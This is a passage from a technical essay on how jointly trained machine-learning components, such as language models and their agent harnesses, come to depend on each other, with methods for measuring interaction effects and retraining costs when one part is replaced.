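Most of the fall is therefore due to a weak component. In one failure without the harness, for example, the later model cleans a potato and carries it to the right place but never puts it down. Wu, Lan and colleagues suspect that practicing under bad guidance taught the model worse behavior. If so, poor fit at one stage caused weakness at the next, and the 34.5 points are not entirely separate from the harness. The four scores can't show whether this happened, because they measure only the finished models.

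Individual task records show what poor fit can look like. In one task, the model had to clean a sponge and place it on a cart. The harness was supposed to track progress and suggest the next step. The system stored the latest action as an entry called "final_action" inside another entry called "action", but the harness looked for a single entry named "action.final_action". That entry didn't exist, so the harness missed the completed cleaning. A second fault could erase earlier evidence that the sponge was clean. The harness kept directing the model to find and clean the sponge, and the model looped until it reached the 50-turn limit. Without the harness, the same model finished in 14 turns. The earlier model succeeded either way, in 14 turns with the harness and 16 without.

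This is an ordinary programming bug, not a private signal. It didn't stop the earlier model, perhaps because that model gave less weight to the harness's advice or took an approach where the advice did no harm. An interaction term includes any harm that depends on the partner, whatever the mechanism, so someone still has to read the failed attempts to find the cause.

The old harness didn't help the earlier model either, so the −13.0 is not evidence that the two worked well together. Comparing the two harnesses tests this more directly. The later model scored 48.5 percent with the harness from its own stage, 17.5 points more than with the old one. If the newer harness helped the earlier model as much, that model would have scored 78.5 + 17.5 = 96.0 percent with it. A lower score would mean that each model did relatively better with the harness from its own stage. Wu, Lan and colleagues don't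 report the earlier model's score with the newer harness, but no pair in the alternating run exceeded 90.5 percent.

Their final method trains the two models on the same task attempts, with extra measures to coordinate the updates, and reaches 97.0 percent. It also seems to produce much less dependence on particular partners. They saved models and harnesses at checkpoints 48 and 144 and tested all four combinations. Three scored 95.0 percent, and the later model with the later harness scored 96.5, so the interaction is 1.5 points. Wu, Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that a harness's value depends on its model. The evidence is thin, because the scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 test tasks, and 1.5 points would be three of them.

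### From four scores to a full table

A swap table for n training runs contains n² scores. Each can be written as

S(aᵢ, bⱼ) = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average of the whole table, αᵢ is how far searcher i's row average lies above μ, and βⱼ is the same for answerer j's column. The pairing effect γᵢⱼ is what remains of the table entry after subtracting μ, αᵢ and βⱼ. By construction, the α values and the β values each sum to zero, and the γ values sum to zero in every row and column.

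The following numbers are invented. They describe three runs of the search system that turned out very unequal.

| | Answerer 1 | Answerer 2 | Answerer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher 1 | **74** | 64 | 60 |
| Searcher 2 | 62 | **64** | 54 |
| Searcher 3 | 56 | 52 | **54** |

The overall average is 60. The searcher effects are +6, 0 and −6, and the answerer effects are +4, 0 and −4. Subtracting the average and both effects from each pair's score leaves +4 for every matched pair and −2 for every mismatched pair.

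Replacing searcher 1 with searcher 3 lowers answerer 1's score by 18 points, 12 because searcher 3 is weaker and 6 because the fit is lost. Replacing searcher 3 with searcher 1 raises answerer 3's score from 54 to 60, because the stronger searcher adds 12 points and the lost fit again subtracts 6.

The matched pairs average 64 and the mismatched pairs 58. To see why the component effects drop out of this difference, note that each αᵢ and βⱼ appears once among the matched pairs and n − 1 times among the mismatched ones. They therefore average to zero in both groups. All the γ values together also sum to zero, so the mismatched ones must sum to minus the total of the matched ones. This gives

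diagonal mean = μ + (1/n) × Σγᵢᵢ

off-diagonal mean = μ − (1/(n(n − 1))) × Σγᵢᵢ

difference = (1/(n − 1)) × Σγᵢᵢ

In the invented table, that is (4 + 4 + 4)/2 = 6. The difference also equals half the average interaction term over all pairs of runs, so the small and large tests measure the same thing.

Ecologists have long faced this problem when they move plants or animals between habitats to test whether populations have adapted to local conditions. A population may do well at home simply because its home is a good place to live. *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation* (Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues, 2013) compares three ways to analyze the results. The first compares each population at home with the same population elsewhere, like reading along a row of the swap table. The second compares the local population with foreign ones in the same habitat, like reading down a column.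 The third compares matched pairs with mismatched pairs across the whole table.

The shortcuts can mislead. In the invented table, the row comparison shows searcher 1 scoring 12 points more with its own answerer than with the others, and searcher 3 scoring no more with its own. Both fit their own answerers equally well, but searcher 3's partner is the weakest answerer. The column comparison gives the first pair an advantage of 15 points and the third pair −3, because differences in searcher quality distort the result. In simulations with eight populations at a time, Blanquart and colleagues detected genuine local adaptation 80 percent of the time with the full comparison, 68 percent with the column comparison and 9 percent with the row comparison.

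They also explain that the matched pairs' advantage has to exceed the scatter among pairing effects that remains after accounting for that advantage, because some pairings will work better than others for no particular reason. Variation between individual organisms, or here between individual test questions, is the wrong comparison. A two-by-two table leaves none of the scatter among pairing effects to measure, because its four scores are just enough to determine the average, the two component differences and the matched advantage. It can show the size of an interaction but not whether training together explains it. Three runs give a three-by-three table, which leaves three degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, and six runs give a six-by-six table, which leaves 24.

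### Percentage points or log odds

The interaction term is calculated by adding and subtracting scores, so it depends on the scale on which they are measured. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revisit a 1978 argument by the psychologist Geoff Loftus that a change of scale can remove any interaction except a crossover, where the better of two options in one condition is the worse one in the other. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, note that the problem affects yes-or-no outcomes and scores near a floor or ceiling. A success rate on a nearly solved benchmark is affected for both reasons, because it summarizes yes-or-no outcomes and is close to the ceiling.

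The usual alternative to percentages is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate as a fraction. It has no floor or ceiling, and a given number of percentage points counts for more near 0 or 100 than near 50. The harness figures become

I = 1.551 − 1.295 + 0.080 − 0.800 ≈ −0.46

The interaction keeps its sign when measured in odds: the old harness multiplied the earlier model's odds of success by 0.77 and the later model's by 0.49. But the table has no crossover, since the old harness hurts both models and the later model is worse in both conditions. A scale that stretched the distance between 78.5 and 82.5 enough would therefore make the interaction disappear. There is no obvious reason to use such a scale, but the 13.0 points shouldn't be treated as a fixed quantity of misfit.

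The second harness table shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Its interaction is 1.5 points, about a ninth of the failed run's 13.0. In log odds it is 0.37, not far below the failed run's 0.46, because the same difference in points is a much larger difference in log odds near the ceiling. The 0.37 is still weak evidence because it rests on only three tasks.

A crossover remains under every change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives a genetic example, a variant that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. For the search system, the equivalent is a searcher that scores higher than its rival when both use its own answerer, but lower when both use the rival's. That pattern is worth looking for first. If it is absent, the advice on drug combinations in *A shape-constrained regression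 and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* carries over well. The paper recommends using log odds by default for bounded outcomes and reporting at least two scales if the right one is uncertain.

### Co-adapted units and layers

Co-adaptation was a concern within single networks before it became one for systems of components. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues described hidden units that help only alongside several specific other units. Such groups can fit the training examples very closely and then fail on new ones. Their remedy, dropout, switches off each hidden unit with a probability of one half each time a training example is presented, so that no unit can depend on another being present. On a standard test of handwritten digits, dropout reduced an ordinary network's errors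 from 160 to about 130, and to about 110 when the researchers also removed a fifth of the input pixels at random.

Hinton and colleagues compared dropout with a theory of sexual reproduction, in which constant reshuffling favors genes that work in many combinations. Other-Play similarly keeps players from relying on a fixed arrangement. Hinton's team inferred that dropout reduced co-adaptation because error fell and the learned features looked more like simple pen strokes, but they didn't measure interactions between units.

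Later work weakened that inference. *Understanding Dropout as an Optimization Trick* (2018) questions whether avoiding co-adaptation fully explains the improvement. In *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, Helmbold and Long (2016) proved that dropout can produce negative weights even when the correct output is the sum of the inputs. Those weights make sense only in combination with others, so they are arguably co-adapted. Dropout therefore doesn't guarantee that units, let alone whole components, will be independent.

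Units that depend on each other make a component hard to replace only when they sit on opposite sides of the boundary between the part being replaced and the part being kept, because units inside one component are replaced together. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, split an eight-layer image classifier at such boundaries. They trained it on 500 classes of photographs, copied its first few layers into a new network and froze them. They then gave the remaining layers random weights and trained those layers on the same photographs.

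The original network classified 62.5 percent of the test images correctly. The new networks matched it when they kept one or two frozen layers. They did worse with three to six, especially four and five, though with six or seven they came close to the original accuracy. When the copied layers could also learn, the drop in accuracy disappeared. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the middle of the original network contained "fragile co-adapted features", which the upper layers could not relearn alone.

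This procedure was a control for a study of transfer between tasks. When the researchers trained the upper layers on 500 different classes, accuracy could fall because the frozen features suited the old classes or because of the cut itself. Retraining the upper layers on the original classes isolated the effect of the cut. The cut accounted for most of the loss at layers three to five, while features specific to the old task accounted for most of it at layers six and seven.

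The test doesn't measure an interaction term, because the new upper layers were trained with the frozen ones and could adapt to them. Upper layers that worked well with the frozen ones did exist, since the original network had them. The loss in performance therefore shows that retraining failed to find equally good upper layers. It doesn't show that upper layers already trained in another run would fail. Each network also took nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor, so there were few runs per layer.

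This distinction may explain why a different test found the most trouble near the output. *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2020) reports results for networks trained separately but in a way meant to make them compatible. Joining the front of one network to the back of another worked slightly less well as the cut moved deeper and considerably less well at the late cuts, with no recovery near the end. Relearning the last layer or two is easy, but the features there may be the most specific to each network and so the hardest to exchange.

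Other studies cast doubt on strong dependence between layers throughout a network. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) found that many layers of a trained network could be reset to their initial weights with little harm, while others could not. *With Greater Distance Comes Worse Performance* (2022) also found that trained early layers can work well with deeper layers reset in this way, and suggests that layers learn semi-independently. *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?* (2021) discusses Yosinski's result alongside the idea that networks lose some ability to redistribute information between layers after an early phase of training. Fresh upper layers might restore that ability, but this would be hard to reconcile with the performance losses at the middle layers.

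Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, trained 512 small five-layer networks with each of two training methods to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At many points during training, Lee copied a network, slightly changed one layer's weights in the copy, and trained the copy and the original side by side. Early on, the other layers responded weakly and in no stable order. Later, the layers next to the changed one responded most and the farthest responded least, in almost every network under one method and in more than nine out of ten under the other. This supports the view that neighboring layers come to depend on each other as they train. But the networks were tiny, and Lee measured how a change in one layer affects another layer's learning, not how much replacing a layer would reduce accuracy.

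### Poor fit without joint training

Components can interact even if they were never trained together. Suppose two thermometers measure the same room, one reading two degrees too high and the other two degrees too low, and a display shows their average, which is exactly right. Repairing only one thermometer makes the display wrong by one degree, and repairing both makes it right again. If the score is minus the size of the display's error, the interaction term is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, with a complete crossover, although nothing was trained. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *JoMoHa*) construct a similar case with two classifiers whose errors offset each other. Improving one of them worsens a third model that combines their outputs.

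They also found that improving one model did harm in a more realistic system for self-driving cars. One model estimates distances from a pair of camera images, and two others use the estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. The developers train each model separately, so the detectors' results never influence the distance model. Wu and colleagues replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. They tried two detector designs and measured average precision, a detection score out of 100.

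| Detector | Old distance model | Better distance model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first design | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, second design | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The car result probably comes from a mismatch between how the distance model is scored and how it is used here. Its error score gives most weight to nearby objects. The new model scores better because it is more accurate for those objects, but it is less accurate farther away, where most of the cars are.

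The pedestrian result has a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new estimates are better. The detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, which seems to have worsened what they learned about nearby ones. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised the first design's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and the second's from 44.10 to 46.14.

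Neither detector had co-adapted with the old distance model, and both could adapt to the new one during retraining. But an engineer who saw only the falling scores could easily have blamed co-adaptation.

### A control with separately trained components

Researchers who blame joint training therefore need a control system with the same kinds of components, the same data and a similar amount of training, but without the joint training. For the search system, the developers could train each searcher on passages that people have labeled as relevant, freeze it, and then train an answerer on its results. The answerer can still adapt to its searcher, but the frozen searcher can't adapt to the answerer.

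The developers would build a swap table for each system and calculate the gap between matched and mismatched pairs. If G is that gap, the part that joint training adds is

G(joint) − G(separate)

Suppose the gap is six points for the jointly trained system and four for the control. Joint training then accounts for two points, and most of the poor fit would have arisen anyway because the answerer adapted to one searcher. The developers could also train the answerers on passages from unrelated searchers. Searcher 1 and answerer 1 would then have no special connection, and their matched gap should be zero apart from chance. The remaining pairing effects would show how much combinations vary when the searchers and answerers haven't adapted to each other.

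The harness study needs a slightly different control because it compares versions of one model instead of separate runs. The researchers could continue training the earlier model for just as long without a learned harness, then test it with the old harness. If the old harness also lowered this model's score by 17 points, the extra harm would come from ordinary changes in the model, not from the alternating training. Wu, Lan and colleagues did train a model without a learned harness, and it reached 89.5 percent. This suggests that training doesn't inevitably ruin the model, which is relevant to the 34.5 points of decline but not to the 13.0 points of worse fit, unless someone also tests that model with the old harness.

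The control should have as many training runs as the joint system. It should also score about as well, because a six-point gap at 70 percent doesn't mean the same thing as a six-point gap at 95 percent.

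## Replacement when the remaining parts may retrain

A company that installs a new searcher will often train the answerer a little more before releasing the system. A frozen comparison can't predict the result of that training, because it doesn't measure how much work it takes to build an equally good system around the new searcher. An answerer that relies heavily on the disambiguation signal fails the frozen comparison but may learn to do without the signal after a few hundred examples, while another answerer may lose only one point at first and never regain it.

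### The cost of recovery

Write b₀ for the answerer at the moment of the swap, and bₖ for the same answerer after k further training steps with the new searcher a′. The recovery cost at tolerance e is the smallest k for which

S(a′, bₖ) ≥ S(a, b₀) − e

Developers can count k in training questions, update steps or computing hours. Reporting both data and steps helps because a team may have plenty of one but little of the other. If the score doesn't reach the target within the budget, the result is the remaining gap.

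Accuracy after retraining is easier to interpret if the old pair also receives extra training. Suppose a new searcher lowers accuracy from 67 to 64 percent, and training the answerer on 5,000 questions brings it back to 67 percent. If the old pair reaches 69 percent after training on 5,000 extra questions, the new pair has regained the original score but is still two percentage points behind the old pair with the extra training.

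In the other run, the developers train a fresh answerer, one that has worked with neither searcher, alongside the new searcher. If it needs 40,000 questions to reach 67 percent, most of what the old answerer had learned was still useful after the replacement. If it needs only 5,000, the old answerer's training with the old searcher didn't help it work with the new one. A weakness in the new searcher affects both answerers, so it can't easily explain a difference in how many questions they need.

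### Replacing one member of a team

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, tested a replacement in a team of three language models that take turns adding messages to a shared text. The models had 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them in alternating turns for 20 stages. They then replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B, a newer model more than five times its size, and compared three ways of spending the same remaining budget:

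- **Direct swap.** The new model joined and training resumed immediately. The score on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell by 18 percent at once and then recovered gradually.
- **Alignment first.** The researchers collected 500 contexts from the existing team's conversations and trained the new model until its responses there stayed close to those of the model it replaced. This removed most of the drop. The team then improved to a substantially higher final score, with reported gains of 27 percent on AIME24 and 24 percent on a test of active reasoning.
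- **Retraining from scratch.** The researchers reset the whole team and trained it for the rest of the budget. It finished below the aligned team.

The new model is much more capable in general, so weakness probably didn't cause the 18 percent drop. Private habits may have caused it, but so may message format, because the new model comes from a different generation and first had to learn the team's protocol. The success of alignment is also hard to interpret, because the new model learned by imitation and may have copied its predecessor's habits. The experiment shows that a different model can take over the position with little difficulty, but not whether the other two models could work with a newcomer built from a description of the role alone.

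*TeamTR* also proves a lower bound on how much each update improves the team's expected score. The bound is the estimated gain minus two penalties, one that grows with the size of the change the update may make and one for estimation error. After a replacement, the same bound holds for every later update. It doesn't cover the replacement itself, as Xie and colleagues point out, so a swap could lower the score by any amount without violating the theorem.

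The result also depends on how the remaining models retrain, because each update to one model changes the text that the others read. If the models train in turn on conversations recorded before any of them changed, the later ones learn from situations that no longer arise. A team of eight small models scored 87.9 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when researchers collected new conversations before every update, and 58.7 percent when they reused old ones. Needing a lot of retraining to recover can therefore be a sign of a poor retraining procedure as well as strong dependence between the models.

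### Ceiling and mismatch

Retraining the remaining components can fix a poor fit with the replacement, but not a weakness in the replacement itself. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) expresses this distinction as an exact equation for a language model and its harness.

The experiments used simple web tasks from the MiniWoB++ benchmark, such as ticking the checkboxes that match a list of labels or clicking five numbered tiles in order. The basic harness allows one click per decision. Five other harnesses add paired clicks, an automatic check, a checking tool, a second model as reviewer, or extra instructions. The tasks are small enough that the researchers could calculate the best possible behavior under each harness, which is rarely feasible for a real system.

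The equation concerns a quantity called the return, J. It rewards the model for finishing the task and charges it for departing from the base model, the version from before this training:

J = E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ − τ log(π(aₜ)/ρ(aₜ)))]

Here π(a) is the probability that the trained model chooses action a, and ρ(a) is the probability that the base model chooses it under the same harness. The symbols rₜ and γ have the same meaning as in the earlier formula for games, and τ sets the size of the charge. The ceiling C is the highest return that any model could achieve under the harness. The mismatch M is the return that a particular model loses through its own choices. The derivation starts with a single decision:

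1. Let Q(a) be the value of action a if every later decision is optimal. A model with choice probabilities π then earns Σ π(a)[Q(a) − τ log(π(a)/ρ(a))].
2. The probabilities that maximize this are π*(a) = ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)/Z, where Z makes them sum to 1. The maximum itself is V = τ log Z.
3. Rearranging step 2 gives Q(a) = V + τ log(π*(a)/ρ(a)). Putting this into step 1 cancels ρ and leaves V − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π*(a)).
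4. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, between the model's choices and the optimal ones. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the decision costs the model τ × KL.
5. The same holds at each later decision the model reaches. Adding up the discounted costs gives M = τ E[Σ γᵗ KLₜ], and therefore J = C − M.

The ceiling doesn't depend on the model's weights, so retraining the model changes only M. A new harness can change both terms. With subscript 1 for the old harness and 2 for the new one, a frozen model's return changes by

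J₂ − J₁ = (C₂ − C₁) − (M₂ − M₁)

After retraining, the new pair beats the old one exactly when its remaining mismatch is smaller than

T = C₂ − J₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + M₁

If T is zero or negative, no amount of retraining will be enough, because mismatch can't fall below zero.

Mu and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Under the old harness, the first action has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0. Under the new harness, the first has a reward of 0 and the second has a reward of u. The base model chooses each action half the time. With τ = 0.5, the best policy for the old harness picks the first action 88 percent of the time. If u is 3, the new harness has a ceiling 1.94 higher, but a model frozen at this policy still mostly picks the first action, so its return falls by 0.52. The frozen model benefits from the new harness only if u is above 7.4, while a fully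 retrained model benefits whenever u is above 1.

### Reversing the order of the fields

To find out why a frozen model fails under a new harness, Mu and colleagues split its error into three parts. They describe the model's preferences by a score for each action, which is τ times the log of the action's probability, with the average over all actions subtracted. Let F₁ and F₂ be the scores of the same frozen model under the old and new harness, and F₁* and F₂* the optimal scores. Then

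F₂ − F₂* = (F₁* − F₂*) + (F₁ − F₁*) + (F₂ − F₁)

The first bracket is the target shift, the change in which actions are best. The second is the training residual, the error the model already had under the old harness. The third is the readout drift, the change in the model's preferences when the harness presents the task differently. In the search system, a more reliable searcher causes a target shift because the answerer should rely on the passages more often. Changing only the layout of the passages should not affect the answers, so any change in them is readout drift. The three parts can partly cancel each other.

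One experiment isolates readout drift. The harness describes each situation in a structured text with named fields for the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields without changing their names or contents. In other versions, they displayed the action menu as a list or reassigned the one-letter codes the model uses to select actions. The menu always showed the current codes. They kept the base model's probabilities fixed in the calculation, so every optimal decision stayed the same.

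| Presentation | Situations where the preferred action changed | Mismatch | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.015 | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 0.484 | 19.2% |
| Action menu as a list | 9.2% | 0.023 | 86.0% |
| Codes shifted by one place | 27.7% | 0.148 | 57.1% |
| Codes in reverse order | 30.0% | 0.130 | 68.2% |
| Codes in random order | 25.3% | 0.110 | 67.6% |

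The ceiling is 0.438 in every row. Reversing the fields lowers the return from 0.423 (0.438 − 0.015) to −0.046 (0.438 − 0.484), and the whole loss comes from readout drift. The model evidently relies on the position of the fields, although their names carry the meaning. It also relies on familiar codes, even when the new ones are visible. Field order plays much the same role as the disambiguation page in third place, except that no signal needs to have been sent, deliberately or accidentally.

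The list format does no harm, so a developer who tested only that change would have concluded that the model was insensitive to presentation. The experiment uses one trained model and doesn't separate sensitivity that training created from any that the base model already had. Because the ceiling is unchanged, retraining could in principle recover the entire loss.

### Which swaps are worth retraining for

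Mu and colleagues next moved the model from the basic harness to the one with paired clicks. They trained one copy with the new harness for 1,024 more updates and, as a control, trained another copy with the old harness for just as long.

| Model | Basic harness | Paired clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.05% | 72.90% |
| Further training with the basic harness | 83.37% | 75.66% |
| Further training with paired clicks | 78.31% | 88.17% |

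In the frozen comparison, the new harness did 12 points worse. After retraining, the new pair completed more tasks than either the original pair or the control. Measured by return, the new harness raised the ceiling by 0.012 but initially raised the mismatch by 0.123, most of which further training removed. The recovery was complete, but it took 1,024 updates, as many as the original training.

After retraining, the model's performance still depended on its harness. The interaction term for the original and retrained models is 85.05 − 72.90 − 78.31 + 88.17 = 22 points. Each model does better than the other with the harness it trained on last, so the interaction is a crossover and no change of scale can remove it.

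Mu and colleagues trained a separate model with each of the six harnesses, which gave them 30 ways to move a model to another harness. Of these moves, 22 failed the frozen comparison. For 13 of the 22, T was zero or negative, which rules out a benefit from retraining. They retrained the models for the other nine. To predict each result, they took T and subtracted the mismatch of a model trained directly with the new harness. They predicted a gain for seven moves and no gain for two, and all nine predictions had the right sign. They recorded eight of the predictions before retraining and calculated the one for the basic harness and paired clicks afterward.

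Five of the nine moves show the pattern:

| Move | Frozen change in return | Predicted change after retraining | Actual change | Change in tasks completed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic to extra instructions | −0.004 | +0.085 | +0.085 | +8.7 |
| Basic to paired clicks | −0.110 | +0.003 | +0.008 | +3.1 |
| Automatic check to extra instructions | −0.018 | +0.042 | +0.045 | −0.5 |
| Reviewer model to checking tool | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.001 | +0.1 |
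| Paired clicks to basic | −0.060 | −0.003 | −0.002 | −2.5 |

The first and fourth moves cause the same small loss when the model is frozen, but after retraining, one ties for the largest gain and the other gains nothing. Across the eight recorded moves, the prediction had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the actual gain, compared with 0.17 for the change measured with the model frozen. A frozen comparison is the right test of the current model, but it doesn't reliably show whether a new harness is worth adopting when the model can be retrained.

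In the third move, the return rises while slightly fewer tasks succeed. This can happen because the return subtracts a penalty for departing from the base model. Extra instructions make the base model more likely to choose well, so the trained model's penalty is smaller. The ceiling therefore reflects this penalty as well as what a model can accomplish with the harness.

Most developers also can't calculate a ceiling. Mu and colleagues used a stronger model in place of the optimum and estimated the ceiling and the mismatch for five coding harnesses from three tasks. The estimated ceiling minus the estimated mismatch ranked the harnesses in the same order as their accuracy on all 39 tasks, and neither estimate did so alone. This is encouraging, but the perfect ranking is partly luck, because the estimates for the top two harnesses differ by only 0.001.

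### Models and harnesses that develop together

In the web tasks, each harness stayed fixed while the model learned. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) let both change in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software while a stronger model revised the tools and automatic messages in its harness. Another model wrote "skills", short pieces of advice about individual training tasks, which the researchers withheld during evaluation. A control model trained with similar skills but only the basic harness. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks.

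| Training | Harness at evaluation | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the evolving harness | Basic | 52.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |
| With the evolving harness | Evolved | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| With the basic harness | Basic | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| With the basic harness | Evolved | 54.2 | 33.3 | 36.9 |

The jointly trained model scores 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points lower without the evolved tools. Much of this drop comes from the tools being useful to any model rather than from dependence, since the control model never trained with them and still scores 2.0, 5.3 and 2.3 points higher with them than without. The jointly trained model gains 2.5 points more from the tools than the control does over all the tasks combined, with a 95 percent interval from 1.0 to 4.2. With the basic harness, it does about as well as the control, so learning with better tools doesn't seem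 to have weakened it.

Tang and colleagues also trained a new copy of the base model with the finished harness. It scored within one point of the original on every benchmark. The harness therefore works with more than one set of weights, although the new copy needed a full training run. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so their intervals don't include variation between runs.

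The results for skills show that a component used only in training can either improve a model's own ability or make the model dependent on that component. In a comparison with the basic harness, models trained without skills averaged 35.3 percent. Training with skills that explained when and why a repair works raised the average to 38.3 percent, even though the models did not receive those skills after training. Training with hints that named the file and the exact change lowered it to 32.7 percent. Those hints let the model skip finding the faulty code, so it evidently learned less about how to find it.

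### Foreign harnesses and borrowed habits

*CoTrace* (2026) describes a method that alternates between improving a harness and training a model on command-line tasks. In one completed cross-test, the old model solved 78 of 102 tasks with the old harness and 82 with the new one, while the new model solved 82 and 86. The new harness added four tasks with either model, so the measured interaction is zero. However, scores vary by about two tasks between repeated trials, so there could still be an interaction of several tasks.

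The other test used software repair problems and a harness from outside the project. With that harness, the final model, which was fine-tuned on records of successful attempts, solved 24.7 percent of the problems, compared with 34.7 percent for the base model. With its own harness, the final model solved 35.0 percent, and it failed to submit a repair on 64 of the 300 problems, down from 155. The base model gained only 2.6 points from a harness developed within the project. A third model, trained by reinforcement learning on its own new attempts, did better than the base model with either harness.

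The most likely explanation is how much the harnesses differ. A harness in the middle of such a process is a revision of the one before it and probably shares most of its formats and tools, while an outside harness shares few of them. Swapping neighboring versions is therefore an easy test, much like swapping copies that share a starting point.

Retraining a component can also make it work less well with a part that already suited it. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) developed a harness around a frozen Qwen model for seven kinds of office and programming work, which raised the model's success rate from 29.2 to 78.0 percent. The harness also helped a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which improved from 84.4 to 93.6 percent. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on Gemini's successful attempts, and its success rate with the new harness fell to 63.1 percent.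 With the original harness, the same training method had raised Qwen's success rate from 29.2 to 35.5 percent.

The retrained model had learned useful knowledge from Gemini, but planning errors rose from 1.1 to 14.6 percent of its serious failures. In one payroll audit, it found the right answer but kept checking its work and never submitted the answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model had copied a planning style that it couldn't carry out and that no longer suited the harness. When Gemini instead rewrote only the faulty step in each of the Qwen model's own attempts, success reached 79.7 percent. This was only 1.7 points above the starting level, so the correction preserved the model's fit with the harness more than it improved it.

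The amount of information in the harness during training also matters. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, compared three harnesses for the household tasks of ALFWorld. The sparsest describes each tool in one line. The other two also list the tools valid at each step, and the richest adds detailed descriptions and the object the agent is carrying. Models that received an informative harness only after training did worse than models that trained with it.

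The researchers also changed the format of the tool calls, so that Go(receptacle="drawer 1"), for example, became ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1"). The instructions described the new format, and the available operations stayed the same. Models trained with the sparse harness still did far worse, including some that had matched the others in the original format. Training with an informative harness made models more robust, perhaps because a model that always sees a list of valid tools learns to read it instead of relying on memorized calls. However, the simulator supplies that list, and developers may not have an equally reliable source for it elsewhere.

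### A harness that carries over

The clearest case of a reusable component comes from a system whose language models were kept frozen. In *HarnessNet*, Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues (2026) built a network of four agents for ALFWorld, each with its own harness and a copy of Qwen3.5-9B. Coding agents revised the harnesses after failed tasks. The model alone had solved 12 percent of the test tasks, and the network with the finished harnesses solved about 70 percent. The researchers then replaced the language model in all four agents and changed nothing else. The network solved 68.8 percent of the tasks with Gemma 4, which is from a different model family, and 49.5 percent with Ornith 1.5, which its developers had fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-9B. Both models had failed most of the tasks on their own.

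The model in Qiu and colleagues' system was frozen, so only the harness adapted. The harness may still have come to fit peculiarities of Qwen, and Ornith's lower score is consistent with some of that. But a harness consists of instructions and code, which another model can usually follow, whereas weights can encode regularities that nobody wrote down, such as the order of the fields in Mu and colleagues' experiment.

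The other studies fit this asymmetry fairly well. The harness that Yu and colleagues developed around Qwen helped Gemini, the tools from Tang and colleagues' joint training helped a model that had never used them, and the new harness in the *CoTrace* cross-test helped the old model as much as the new one. The larger failures occurred when researchers gave a trained model an unfamiliar harness, or retrained it in a way that didn't suit its existing harness. A harness can also be bad whichever model uses it, like the outdated one in the *JoMoHa* experiments, which made both models worse. With that exception, the evidence suggests that trained models depend on their harnesses more than the harnesses depend on the models, and that an engineer can more safely keep the harness and change the model than the reverse.

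### Setting a budget in advance

A recovered score after retraining doesn't by itself show that a part is replaceable, because the remaining parts may have learned to do its job. Suppose the new searcher returns five blank pages. With unlimited training, the answerer could memorize the encyclopedia and get back to 67 percent, although no component searches anymore. The developers can detect this by testing the retrained answerer without any passages. If its score in that condition has risen from 60 to 66 percent, it has taken over most of the searcher's job.

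The objection is false as a general claim. In 13 of Mu and colleagues' swaps, the new harness's ceiling was too low for any retrained model to beat the original pair. Training can also miss a suitable solution that exists, as it did when Yosinski and colleagues retrained the upper layers of an image classifier on top of its frozen middle layers. Yu and colleagues' model became a worse fit as it trained on Gemini's attempts.

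The objection is still right that the amount of retraining matters, so researchers should set a limit on it before the swap. Otherwise they can continue until the score recovers, or pick the best of many saved versions, and far too many components will pass. A test can disprove a specific claim such as "replaceable to within one point after 5,000 questions". Mu and colleagues set a good example in the paired-click experiment by fixing the number of updates and the schedule of measurements before they began.

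The right retraining budget depends on the purpose of the test. A company might allow what it would normally spend on an upgrade, while a researcher comparing several systems might allow each the same fraction of its original training cost. Publishing scores from throughout retraining lets readers apply their own budgets.

The budget should specify the source of the data as well as the amount. In *CoTrace*, training on 149 to 308 successful attempts per round, pooled from many candidate harnesses, produced no model good enough to adopt. With 30 to 50 attempts from the harness in use, two of five models passed, for a total gain of six tasks. The two recipes also differed in how fresh the data was and how many examples they took from each task, so the match with the harness may not explain the whole difference.

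The developers also need to state which components may learn, since each additional component that learns gives the system another way to compensate for a poor replacement. In the strictest test that still allows training, they freeze both components and train only a small layer that joins them, as in model stitching.

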